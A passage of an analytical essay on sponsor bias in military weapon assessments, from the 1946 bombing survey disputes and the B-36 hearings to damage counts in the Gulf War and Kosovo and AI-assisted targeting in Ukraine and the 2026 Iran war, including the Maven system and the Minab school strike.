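- An outline said that the United States had underestimated how well carrier aircraft could neutralize Japan's land-based aircraft. Nitze dropped this as well.
- A draft treated adapting the armed forces to the atomic bomb as more important than giving the air forces an independent role. The published report recommended "an equal and coordinate position for a third establishment" beside the army and navy.

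Ofstie objected that the recommendation for a third service was "totally unsupported" by the survey's work and had nothing to do with what Truman had asked for. He had his own reasons, since a separate air force might have taken over the navy's aircraft. But he was right that the survey's evidence about bombing and shipping could not settle how to organize a defense department. In June 1947 he showed the drafts to a House committee, shortly after an AAF general had quoted the published recommendation as support for an independent air force.

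The two divisions also wrote rival histories of the air war. In early 1946 Nitze blocked the navy's first attempt, which said that naval action had played "the principal as well as the deciding part". Ofstie's division then wrote a calmer version, *Campaigns of the Pacific War*, and a representative of Anderson's division agreed to the final text. Late that year Nitze blocked Anderson's first attempt too. Anderson produced a second, *Air Campaigns of the Pacific War*. Ofstie called it a "vicious and deliberate attempt" to discredit the navy, and Nitze promised him that it would not appear without the navy's agreement. The Government Printing Office published it in July 1947 anyway.

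D'Olier had overruled Nitze, explaining that he wanted to save Nitze embarrassment. McMullen thinks D'Olier gave in to Anderson's pressure in the hope of ending the quarrel, while Gentile thinks he took the airmen's side. Gentile's reading fits D'Olier's other behavior better. A former head of the American Legion, the veterans' organization, D'Olier sent the survey's summary reports to all 48 of the Legion's state commanders, and he was proud of the part the reports had played in reorganizing the armed services. *Air Campaigns* came out too late to have much effect on the reorganization, in the same month that Truman signed the law creating a separate Air Force.

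The two histories make different claims about victory. Ofstie's division wrote that Japan was "in fact a defeated nation" by January 1945, before the heaviest bombing of its cities began. That would make the bombers unnecessary for Japan's defeat, though perhaps not for its surrender. Anderson's division wrote that air power could make an enemy country surrender "without surface invasion", which is close to claiming that air power was sufficient. But the bombers flew from islands that American ships and troops had captured, and submarines had sunk much of Japan's shipping.

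McMullen argues that the feud did not taint the survey's main findings, because only six reports carried the chairman's seal and those were complete before Anderson's *Air Campaigns* appeared. His argument addresses the book's influence but not the changes to Nitze's drafts, since Nitze's summary was one of the chairman's reports.

The navy and the airmen did not dispute the claim that Japan would soon have surrendered without the atomic bomb. Gentile points out that the claim suited both, because the navy could credit its blockade and the airmen their fire raids. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb and so had his own interest in the question, reported in June 1946 that the bomb had not won the war alone but "most certainly ended it". The survey's secretary advised the White House against publishing Groves's report at that time, because the two accounts would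 confuse the public.

### The 1949 hearings

The services kept arguing about money after the Air Force became independent. In April 1949 the secretary of defense canceled the navy's planned giant aircraft carrier, the *United States*. The navy responded by criticizing the Air Force's newest bomber, the B-36, which could carry atomic bombs to the Soviet Union from American bases. The House Armed Services Committee held hearings on the bomber in August and heard the navy's case in October, when 36 witnesses testified, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

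According to Gentile, the navy's side used the survey in testimony and in an anonymous article, "The Strategic Bombing Myth", that reached members of the committee.

| Who | What they took from the survey | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Admiral Arthur Radford | Bombing whole cities had not worked | Using B-36s against Soviet cities would not work either |
| Admiral Ofstie | Oil and transport had been the best targets | Bombers should hit those first, with the navy in the main role |
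| General Vernon Megee, Marine Corps | Tactical aircraft had helped to wreck enemy transport | Tactical aircraft would matter in a war with the Soviet Union |
| Commander Eugene Tatom, navy | Burns and radiation in Japan fell off sharply beyond 6,500 feet | The atomic bomb was less destructive than people thought |
| "The Strategic Bombing Myth" | Selected passages on the failures of bombing | The AAF's methods had been a "total failure" |

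Most of this was selective. Tatom told the committee that someone in ordinary clothes could stand at one end of a runway at Washington's airport and escape serious injury from an atomic bomb exploding at the other. The N.Z. Press Association's *Quarrel About Strategy* reported the distance he called safe as about a mile and a quarter, roughly the 6,500 feet in the survey's medical report. He did not mention the companion report, which described the destruction of the two cities.

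Radford had a better case, since the surveyors really had found that raids on cities did little to cut war production. But those raids used ordinary bombs, so the finding could not show what atomic bombs would do. An air force general had told Congress that one atomic bomb did the work of about 200 planeloads of ordinary bombs.

The Air Force had used the survey in the earlier hearings on independence, when General Carl Spaatz quoted its judgment that the air war in Europe had been "decisive". In 1949 Air Force leaders mostly objected to how others quoted the survey. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the chief of staff, said that critics were taking excerpts out of context, and D'Olier wrote a letter accusing "The Strategic Bombing Myth" of grossly misstating the survey's conclusions. The Gisborne Herald's *Army & Air Chiefs Hit Out at Navy's Criticism* (1949) reports that Vandenberg insisted the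 bomber could evade radar, fight off enemy fighters and bomb accurately enough.

Navy witnesses also called the bombing of cities immoral. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, answered that strategic bombing was "our first-priority retaliatory weapon", according to Time's *The Incorrigible & Indomitable*. Gentile doubts that Ofstie, at least, was sincere in this moral objection. About a year earlier, Ofstie had favored using atomic bombs on Moscow and other Soviet cities, and had proposed in a classified memorandum that the United States strike first.

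Gentile is less convincing about General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the Air Force's strategic bombers. LeMay told the committee that his bombers would get through but would not necessarily win a war, and that winning would take a balanced mix of forces. Gentile calls this answer "bureaucratically astute". Meilinger objected, with good reason. If praising bombers and admitting their limits both show bias, nothing a general says could count against the accusation.

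### Signs of sponsor bias

A sponsor's interest affects how strongly a finding should count as evidence, though it does not make the finding false. Consider a reader who thinks there is an even chance that a weapon was decisive, in one agreed sense of the word. If a neutral assessor who is right nine times in ten says that it was, the reader's probability should rise from 0.5 to 0.9. If the assessor instead works for the weapon's owner, and says "decisive" nine times in ten when it is true but also six times in ten when it is false, the same verdict should raise the probability only to 0.6. If this second assessor says the weapon was *not* decisive, the probability should fall to 0.2. Galbraith's findings on ball bearings therefore deserve more trust than Anderson's on air power.

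The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure an assessor's bias this neatly. But a reader can look for some signs of it:

- **The questions.** Memoranda and terms of reference show what the sponsor wanted to know. If no likely answer could have hurt the sponsor, a favorable verdict means little.
- **The staff.** Look for people judging their own work, as Perera did in Germany and Solly Zuckerman did for the British.
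- **The drafts.** A conclusion that grows stronger between drafts without new evidence is suspicious, and so is a criticism that disappears.
- **The recommendations.** Check whether they follow from the evidence the assessors collected. Nitze's third service did not.
- **Agreement between rivals.** This is reassuring only if at least one of them would have gained by disagreeing.
- **Missing assessments.** The United States carried out no comparable survey of the bombing in Korea or Vietnam, but the Air Force commissioned one after its success in the 1991 Gulf War. Peter Woolley, in his review of Gentile, noted another gap. The Air Force had not studied interventions in which the United States did no strategic bombing, and without those cases for comparison it is hard to tell how effective bombing is. Someone who reads only the surveys that exist will probably think bombing works better than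 it does.

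## The Gulf War and Kosovo: weapon claims checked after the war

The Air Force's survey was one of several assessments of the 1991 Gulf War. The Department of Defense gave Congress its own account, *The Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992), and that summer congressional auditors began checking claims made by the department and the weapon makers.

Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition bombed Iraqi forces for 43 days from 17 January 1991, and its main ground campaign took the last 100 hours. Much of the credit for the quick victory went to new weapons: laser-guided bombs, Tomahawk cruise missiles, and the F-117, a "stealth" aircraft that radar struggles to detect. By 1993 the Pentagon was citing their performance to justify buying more of them.

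### The Air Force's own survey

Donald Rice, the secretary of the Air Force, conceived the Gulf War Air Power Survey and modeled it on the USSBS. Eliot Cohen, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, directed it from August 1991. Paul Nitze, who had written the 1946 summary report on Japan, chaired the review committee. Civilians ran most of the task forces, retired officers from the other services joined the staff, and authors were free to reach conflicting conclusions.

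Cohen's staff had no Iraqi documents because Saddam Hussein was still in power, whereas the USSBS teams had gone through captured German records. The staff therefore knew much more about what the coalition had dropped than about what Iraq had lost. Williamson Murray, the main author of the U.S. Air Force volume on operations, wrote that even the number of tanks destroyed was "open to dispute", and doubted that Saddam's records would be trustworthy if historians ever saw them.

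In *Victory Misunderstood*, the defense analyst Stephen Biddle (1996; not the Biddle cited earlier on the Second World War) estimated from the survey's data that bombing before the ground attack had destroyed about 48 percent of Iraq's tanks in the theater, 30 percent of its armored troop carriers and just under 60 percent of its artillery. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best force, had lost less than 24 percent of its tanks. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing. The surveyors had concluded that US Central Command, which ran the war, overcounted armor losses by about 300 during the war.

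They also wrote that the loss of equipment "was not decisive in any direct way", because the Iraqi army never ran out of tanks or guns. The bombing seems to have had more effect by changing how Iraqi soldiers behaved. Crews learned that aircraft were hunting their vehicles, so they stayed away from the vehicles. The US Marine Corps estimated that most of the Iraqi armored vehicles destroyed on its front were empty at the time. Many soldiers had deserted. The surveyors estimated the Iraqi force at 200,000 to 220,000 men on the eve of the ground attack, compared with Central Command's wartime figure of 547,000, though nobody knows how many had been there originally.

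The lower tank count is more credible for coming from a survey that the Air Force itself had commissioned.

### The hunt for mobile missiles

The surveyors were bluntest about Scuds, the ballistic missiles that Iraq fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia from trucks. They called the effort to stop the missiles the "most frustrating and least satisfactory aspect of the air campaign", a passage quoted in *Square Peg in a Round Hole* by the pseudonymous blogger secretaryrofdefenserock. Iraq launched 88 Scuds during the war. Coalition aircraft wrecked or neutralized its 64 fixed launch positions in western Iraq in the first days, but Iraq never tried to use them.

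Mobile launchers were much harder to find. A crew could be five miles from its launch site within ten minutes, which left aircraft 78 square miles to search. According to Air Force Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*, the allies flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets. Time reported that American commanders had announced destroying 16 mobile launchers, while Iraq said it had lost none. According to the magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, UN inspectors later found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed any, and many of the supposed launchers turned out to be fuel trucks or similar vehicles.

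The hunt for launchers may still have worked to some extent. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought that the number of wrecked launchers was perhaps the wrong measure, and compared Iraq's rate of fire in 1991 with its rate against Iranian cities in 1988. It concluded that the coalition had slowed the launches significantly. This is plausible, because crews fire fewer missiles when they have to hide. But the 1988 attacks are a weak baseline, since Iraq may have had other reasons to fire at a different pace in 1991.

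### What the auditors found

The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, spent more than three years on its study. Senator David Pryor and Representative John Dingell had asked how well individual weapons had worked, whether the makers' claims were true, and whether expensive weapons were worth their price. GAO published a summary, *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), and a fuller version a year later, after the Pentagon declassified about 85 percent of the secret material.

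GAO combined a database built by the Air Force's surveyors with the Defense Intelligence Agency's wartime damage reports. The database held more than a million pieces of information about strikes on 862 targets, and the damage reports estimated how well each target could still function. For every target that appeared in both, GAO compared the bombs dropped with the result. It rated each result as fully successful or not, and then averaged the tonnage. It also interviewed more than 100 pilots.

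The fuller version, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), compares several postwar claims with the records.

| Claim by the Pentagon or manufacturers | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| F-117 bombs hit their targets 80 percent of the time | 41 to 60 percent |
| Tomahawk missiles succeeded 98 percent of the time | The figure described launches and did not show how many missiles hit |
| One laser-guided bomb destroys one target | On average, 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions per destroyed target |
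| Sensors find targets in any weather | Cloud, smoke, dust, humidity and height weakened or defeated them |

A Tomahawk can launch successfully and then crash or miss, so the launch success rate is weak evidence of damage. GAO found that some reported F-117 hits lacked supporting video or conflicted with other records. It also looked at failures that had stopped pilots from dropping their bombs at all. The success rate per planned strike, which planners need when deciding how many aircraft to send, can be much lower than the hit rate per bomb dropped. If aircraft release their bombs on three out of four planned strikes, and 80 percent of those bombs hit, only 60 percent of the planned strikes succeed.

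The bombs used per destroyed target averaged 55 tons, but the amount varied widely. Across the 12 target categories, the average ranged from 0.8 to 43.9 tons for guided munitions and from 6.7 to 152.6 tons for unguided ones. Guided munitions made up 8 percent of the tonnage and 84 percent of the cost, so they cost about 60 times as much per ton as unguided ones.

GAO called Desert Storm "a highly successful and decisive military operation" and perhaps the most successful American war of the century. It considered even the lower F-117 hit rate highly effective. But it applied "decisive" to the whole operation, and said only that the air campaign had "helped" to liberate Kuwait. It declined to judge whether attacks on strategic targets had contributed more than attacks on the army in the field, because it could not determine this from the data.

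### The reply from the Air Force's supporters

Air Force Magazine, which belongs to an association of the Air Force's supporters, accused the auditors in *GAO Launches a Dud* (1996) of giving the impression that stealth and precision had made no difference. It pointed out that F-117s flew 2 percent of the combat sorties but attacked more than 40 percent of the strategic targets, including the most dangerous ones in Baghdad.

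Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, made the best technical objection. GAO had pooled every strike that fell between two damage reports and shared the result evenly among the aircraft involved. Suppose an F-117 wrecks a command bunker on Monday, but no damage report arrives until Thursday. On Tuesday and Wednesday, other aircraft drop 40 tons of ordinary bombs on the rubble. GAO's method gives those aircraft part of the credit for destroying the bunker and counts their 40 tons toward the bombs used to destroy it.

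Kaminski was right about this, and GAO had admitted that the damage reports could not separate one weapon's effects from another's. The average of 55 tons is therefore the amount commanders used on a destroyed target, which may be far more than it took to destroy it. That average is still useful, since future commanders will also wait for damage reports and bomb some targets twice. Kaminski's objection also applies to the Pentagon's and the manufacturers' claims about how well guided bombs performed, because those claims came from the same wartime data.

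The magazine's figure was 2.2 guided munitions per destroyed target, compared with 176 bombs in Vietnam and 9,000 in the Second World War. Even if every guided munition was a 2,000-pound bomb, that is only 2.2 tons per target, a fifth of GAO's average. Part of the difference may come from the definition of "target", which in GAO's records could mean a whole air base with many aim points.

Both sides had something at stake. The magazine was defending weapons that the Air Force wanted to buy. A GAO author had told the New York Times anonymously that officials had lied about the F-117 to sell the next generation of aircraft. This suggests that at least some people at GAO had firm views too.

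A different error affected the count of weapons sites. According to wartime damage reports, the coalition had destroyed 16 of 21 nuclear, biological and chemical sites. After the war, UN inspectors searched more than 60 places for chemical weapons alone. The count of 16 may have been right, but the reported success rate was far too high because planners had not known about many of the sites.

### Refighting the battle of 73 Easting

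GAO could compare claims with records, but no record shows how the war would have gone without the new weapons. Stephen Biddle tried to estimate that with a computer. He wanted to explain why the coalition's losses were far below published forecasts. Enemy forces killed about 240 of its 795,000 troops, a rate less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967.

He concentrated on one battle. On 26 February 1991, in a sandstorm, three troops of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment ran into a Republican Guard brigade near a map line called 73 Easting. By the end of the night the Americans had destroyed 113 armored vehicles and lost one of their own to Iraqi fire. Researchers later reconstructed what each vehicle had done, minute by minute. Biddle's colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, loaded this record into a combat simulation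 called Janus and reran the battle with particular conditions changed.

They varied two American technologies and two Iraqi mistakes. The technologies were the thermal sight, which let tank crews see through the sandstorm more than 1,600 meters farther than the Iraqis could, and control of the air, which had driven many Iraqi crews out of their vehicles. The first mistake was that the Guard had parked its tanks behind heaps of sand instead of digging them into the ground. The heaps were visible from thousands of meters away and did not stop shells. The second was that the Guard's forward observers had failed to warn the main force, so many crews were in air raid shelters when the shooting started.

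| Simulated battle | Thermal sights | Control of the air | Iraqi tanks dug in | Iraqis warned | US vehicles lost, of 68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost 50 |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 5 |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | About 2 |
| D | No | Yes | No | Yes | 39 |
| E | No | Yes | No | No | 16 |
| F | No | No | No | No | 40 |
| G, Americans strung out | Yes | Yes | No | No | More than 25 |

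When the enemy corrected both mistakes, the Americans lost most of their force despite having all their technology. Thermal sights cannot detect tanks hidden below ground until the attacker is close. When the enemy still made just one of the mistakes, American losses stayed very low. The technology also mattered, because without thermal sights or control of the air, the Americans lost 40 vehicles even against an enemy who made both mistakes.

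Biddle concluded that the low losses came from the interaction between technology and skill, which makes it impossible to divide the credit between them. Going by runs F and A, the two technologies saved 38 vehicles and the two Iraqi mistakes saved almost 50, which adds up to more vehicles than the Americans had. A company that makes thermal sights and a general who trains tank crews could each cite a simulation to claim most of the credit for the victory.

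Biddle thought new technology mainly made the consequences of mistakes more severe, and he concluded that cutting training to pay for it would be unwise. Many analysts instead thought the Gulf War had begun a "revolution in military affairs" based on precision weapons and information, an idea that some writers on military AI have since taken up.

By default, Janus gives both sides American-quality crews, so run A describes a brigade with Iraqi equipment and soldiers as good as the Americans, which few armies could field. The US Army's own version, with tanks only partly dug in, gave results much closer to runs B and C. In every run the vehicles also followed the routes they had taken in 1991. A real commander who was losing half his vehicles would probably have stopped and called for artillery. The base case came close to the real battle, with two losses compared with one in 1991, but this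 checks only one of the eight runs.

Biddle also had evidence that didn't come from computer simulations. Marines in 1960s tanks without thermal sights attacked prepared Iraqi positions and lost even fewer tanks than the Army. At the Army's training center in California, skilled crews playing the enemy in simulated Soviet tanks almost always beat visiting units in America's best tanks.

### The replies to Biddle

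The next year, Biddle summarized and answered his critics in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle 1997). The political scientist Daryl Press argued that either technology or skill alone would have been enough for a lopsided victory, so neither was necessary. At Burqan, Marines with older equipment beat an Iraqi counterattack without loss, and he took this to show that skill was enough. He took the battle of Wadi al Batin, where American M1 tanks easily beat Iraqi tanks at short range, to show that technology was enough.

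Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is easier than attacking. The Iraqis at Wadi al Batin were hardly skilled opponents. At least 76 of their tanks scored only four to eleven hits in total at point-blank range, but they still knocked out four M1s.

Press and Biddle were also explaining different things. Press asked why the coalition won so one-sidedly, and counted the 1967 war as a similar result, while Biddle asked why the coalition lost so few people, even compared with Israel in 1967. Press could be right that either advantage was enough to rout the Iraqis, and Biddle right that it took both to do so with hardly any deaths. Biddle has the better case on the low losses, because the battles Press cites don't show attackers with older weapons and no air cover taking prepared positions with almost no losses.

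The other critics had worked on the Air Force's survey. Barry Watts, writing with Thomas Mahnken, said that Biddle had built a theory of future war on a single brief battle. They offered "situation awareness", or how well each side knew what was happening around it, as a better explanation. Biddle answered that the simulations filled about eight of his 40 pages. Thomas Keaney stressed air power. Neither criticism refutes Biddle's argument, but Watts and Mahnken were right to question how far one battle can be generalized. The desert was flat, the sandstorm gave thermal sights an unusual advantage, and nobody has shown that a battle in a forest would produce the same numbers.

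### Counting tanks in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its forces from driving ethnic Albanians out of the province of Kosovo. NATO won without a ground invasion, and the argument afterwards was about how many Yugoslav army vehicles its pilots had hit.

*Disjointed War* (Nardulli, Perry and colleagues, 2002), a RAND research institute study for the US Army, lists the main counts side by side. The Serb figures come from Air Force Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), by Rebecca Grant, who had advised the Air Force on its analysis of the war.

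| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armored personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Serb general, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

Newsweek took its numbers from a draft by a team of about 30 military specialists whom General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, had sent to Kosovo. They visited almost every site where a pilot had reported a hit and counted the wrecks. NATO's September figures came from a larger group under Brigadier General John Corley, which started from 1,955 pilots' reports and accepted 1,102 as "successful strikes" because another source, such as cockpit video or a satellite image, supported each one.

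A successful strike meant only that a pilot had apparently attacked a real target, not that the vehicle was destroyed. The bomb might have broken a track that a mechanic could fix in an afternoon. Newsweek's count of 14 wrecks also left out 12 self-propelled guns, as Air Force Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) pointed out. The comparison should therefore be 26 wrecks against 93 strikes.

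That leaves 67 strikes without a wreck. The Air Force's defenders said the Serbs had removed the damaged vehicles before the team began work in July, weeks or months after the strikes. Grant wrote that the Serbs had sent in about 100 heavy transporters. Newsweek's John Barry replied in Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000) that the team had looked for drag marks and debris and found neither, but Corley had told reporters that tow marks were clearly visible. Barry also criticized the second sources. In 55 percent of the accepted strikes there was only one, and in just over four in ten of those it was a flash detected by a satellite. A flash shows that a bomb went off, but usually not what it hit. If Barry was right, more than a fifth of NATO's confirmed strikes had no real confirmation. Stephen Aubin, who answered him for the magazine, said the single sources were strong enough to remove all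 doubt, but did not explain how a flash could do so.

Nardulli and colleagues mostly sided with the low counts. They saw little reason for the Serbs to risk air attack to recover useless wrecks, and the units that left Kosovo looked intact and in good spirits. NATO had reported that B-52 bombers and other aircraft destroyed many vehicles around Mount Pastrik, but searchers found no wrecked equipment there. Under an arms-control agreement, Yugoslavia declared 1,025 tanks at the start of 1999 and 1,016 a year later. These declarations are weak evidence by themselves, because Yugoslavia could have lied and damaged tanks still counted, but they fit the 14 wrecked tanks better than 93 destroyed ones.

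The Army paid for this study and had an interest in showing that aircraft need soldiers on the ground to flush out an enemy. But Clark, also an Army general, had an interest in the higher numbers, because he had insisted on attacking Yugoslav forces in Kosovo when his air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Short, preferred fixed targets such as bridges and power stations.

Grant asked whether Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav leader, would have given in if his army had still been intact. If the low counts are right, he gave in with his army largely intact. Nardulli and colleagues gave much of the credit to the bombing of Yugoslavia's infrastructure, and also described how Russia, the one major power that might have backed him, joined in presenting NATO's terms. The failure to hit the army mattered most to the Albanians NATO was trying to protect. The number of Yugoslav ground troops in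 Kosovo more than tripled during the bombing, and through April they kept expelling Albanians with little interference from the air.

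## AI-assisted targeting in Ukraine and Iran

NATO pilots over Kosovo had trouble finding concealed army vehicles. Militaries now use AI to search for such targets, and two wars provide the first large tests. In Ukraine, software steers some small drones during the last part of an attack. In the 2026 war with Iran, American officers used AI to find targets and choose weapons for them. Nearly all the figures on how well these systems worked come from the armed forces and companies involved, or from anonymous officials.

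### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

The typical attack drone in Ukraine is a small, cheap aircraft that carries an explosive and crashes into its target. A pilot steers it by radio, using the view from its camera. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link before the drone arrives, so some operators now control the drone through a fiber-optic cable that trails behind it. AI guidance is another way around jamming. The pilot flies the drone into the area and picks out a target, and the software steers it the rest of the way. John Arquilla, a longtime American defense analyst, writes in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that Ukraine has thousands more drones than trained operators, so one person often oversees several drones and leaves the final strike to AI.

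Supporters of AI-assisted targeting claim large gains. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put the success rate of attack drones at 10 to 20 percent with ordinary piloting and 70 to 80 percent with autonomous guidance. If that is right, Ukraine needs one or two drones per hit with autonomous guidance, instead of five to ten.

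The gain depends on which attacks are counted. Software that takes over at the end of the flight can help only the drones that get that far with a target in view, so the success rate for those drones will be higher than the rate for all drones launched. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian source quoted in Air Force Times, said automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. If the software locks on to half the targets and hits three-quarters of those, it hits about 38 percent overall. That would still be a big improvement on piloting by hand, but only half the rate Bondar gave.

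The share of casualties that drones cause is even weaker evidence about AI. In early 2025 Roman Kostenko, the secretary of the defense committee in Ukraine's parliament, said drones caused about 70 percent of casualties on both sides. People were flying most of those drones by hand. CSIS's *The Evolution of Airpower*, which covers events up to the middle of that year, judged that AI-enabled autonomous weapons had "barely been deployed". The share also does not show how many soldiers would have survived without drones, since an army with fewer drones would have fired more shells if it had them.

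Arquilla credits AI drones with helping to slow the Russians, who he says have gained less ground per day than the British did on the Somme in 1916. The comparison is weak evidence about AI. The British advanced slowly against machine guns and artillery, with no drones on either side, and the front in Ukraine was already moving slowly before Ukraine scaled up its AI drones, which Arquilla says happened in the past year. Neither Russia nor Ukraine controls the air, and both have dug in, which could also explain the slow advance. A better test would compare parts of the front where AI-guided drones arrived early with similar parts where they arrived late.

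### What Maven did in Iran

The main AI system that American forces used against Iran was the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyze drone video, and Palantir, a data company, builds it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how it works:

1. Maven combines data from drones, satellites, radar and intercepted signals on a single map. The version at US Central Command, which ran the war, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
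2. Image-recognition software marks possible targets with a yellow box, and a person checks the label.
3. Once an officer selects a target, Maven ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it by distance, time and fuel.
4. The officer orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

Language models let users query all this data in plain English, as Anthropic's Claude did in the Iran war. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the combined system can also read damage reports after an attack and draw up a new list of targets within minutes.

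The best evidence that Maven saves labor comes from army exercises in 2023 and 2024. CSIS cites an assessment that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, but the difference is about a hundredfold, so the saving would be large even if the assessment greatly exaggerated it.

Maven identified objects with about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather. The software has improved since then, but speed and accuracy still need separate scores, because faster software can produce more mistakes for people to catch. At the rates above, analysts who check 100 objects make 16 mistakes, while software that checks 1,000 makes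 400.

### How many targets, and how fast

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After three weeks the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS figures reported by Al-Monitor (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

CSIS called the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but that claim is doubtful. In 1991 the coalition carried out more than 42,000 strikes on Iraq in 43 days, nearly 1,000 a day, without such software. Several of those strikes often went to the same target, so the number of targets per day was lower, but a tenfold gain would still need better evidence. The first day of a war also makes any targeting system look better than it is, because planners can prepare the target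 list for months. The later pace, when planners had to find new targets as they went, is probably a better guide.

Arquilla calculated that 500 targets a day left just under three minutes for each, and argued that people therefore had too little time to think. That would be the time spent on each target only if a single team reviewed them one after another. Fifty teams working in parallel could spend more than two hours on each. The number of reviewers is not public, so the actual time per target can't be calculated.

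Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in March that people would remember this as the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI (*The First AI-Driven War?*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). But when Al-Monitor asked how Maven had performed, Palantir and the Pentagon declined to comment.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to KEYT. The building had once been part of a military base, and American target data still listed it that way.

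Accounts of AI's part in the error changed over the following months. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that a common human error was more likely. In July, three sources told CNN that officers had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), those warnings were built into the Pentagon's targeting platform. The Decoder reported that the military had also missed a note identifying the site as a school. According to Erfan (2026), in the partisan newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Bloomberg reported in September that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI.

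These accounts are more compatible than they seem. The bad data was years old and the software warned about it, so it would be wrong to say that the AI mistook a school for a base. But the military had adopted the system to move faster, and people moving fast skip checks. Assessing Maven's role fairly requires asking whether officers working without it, and so handling far fewer targets, would have looked at a recent photograph.

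One known error is also not enough to estimate an error rate. Arquilla writes that air strikes hit nearly two dozen more schools and 10 hospitals in the following weeks, but it is unclear how many of these strikes were targeting mistakes, how many were near misses, and how many would have happened without AI.

### The June 2025 strikes on nuclear sites

Officials had already disagreed about bomb damage in Iran in June 2025, when American forces struck its nuclear sites and President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the nuclear program. Jewish Virtual Library's *The U.S.-Israeli Joint War on Iran* recounts that a leaked estimate by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, suggested that Iran had moved much of its enriched uranium beforehand and that the strikes had set the program back only months. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, replied that new intelligence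 showed far more severe damage.

The two estimates may have concerned different things. Bombs can destroy the halls where Iran enriched uranium and leave the uranium usable, and "obliterated" does not distinguish between these outcomes. Later evidence does not fully support either side. *As U.S. goals shift after 6 months of Iran war* (Price, 2026) reported that about 440 kilograms of enriched uranium probably lay buried under three of the bombed sites, which suggests that Iran had not moved most of it. But the administration did the most to undermine its own claim. When it went to war again eight months later, Trump's aides said that Iran had been weeks away from a bomb.

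The administration later fired the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, according to Egypt Independent. Whatever the reason, analysts who estimate damage in the next war will have noticed the firing.

### Counting Iran's missiles

Destroying Iran's missiles was one of the main aims of the 2026 war. Iran probably had about 2,500 ballistic missiles before the war, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The table uses that figure to convert each later claim into a number of missiles.

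| When | Source | Claim | Missiles left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | Trump | 90% of missiles and launchers knocked out | 250 |
| Early May | US official, citing intelligence | Iran kept about 70% | 1,750 |
| Mid-May | Trump | 82% gone | 450 |
| November | US intelligence, low confidence | 1,500 to 2,500 | 1,500 to 2,500 |

The early May figure comes from a Washington Post story that Daily Sabah's *US intelligence says Iran can withstand Hormuz blockade for months* summarized. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) reported the November figure. Even the lowest intelligence estimate is more than three times what Trump's mid-May claim implies. The 70 percent remained after Iran had fired many missiles at Israel and at American bases, so the bombing destroyed less than 30 percent.

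The gap came partly from how the Americans attacked. They were short of bunker-busting bombs, so they often sealed the entrances to underground missile sites instead of destroying what was inside, according to Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*. Photographs of collapsed tunnels can make such strikes look more successful than they were. The Iranians dug out almost all of the underground stores, repaired damaged missiles and finished some that had been under construction, much as German workers kept restarting the Leuna oil plant.

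Faster software would not have fixed this and could have made it worse. If officers record a sealed site as destroyed, a system that builds new target lists from damage reports will stop suggesting it as a target.

The intelligence estimates could also be wrong, since they rest on the same kind of indirect evidence and the officials who leaked them may have disliked the war. But they do not come from the people claiming victory, and Iran's continued missile fire supports them.

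### Which war aims the United States met

Trump and his officials stated many aims and changed some of them. The table lists the main aims and their status in the summer of 2026, mostly from Price and from a review by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank that considered the war a mistake.

| Aim | Result |
|---|---|
| Destroy Iran's missiles and missile industry | Iran kept most of its missiles and could rebuild in months |
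| Destroy its navy | Largely met, with 161 vessels destroyed, but small fast boats still threatened shipping |
| Keep it from getting a nuclear weapon | It had none, but still needed about a year to build one, as it had the previous summer |
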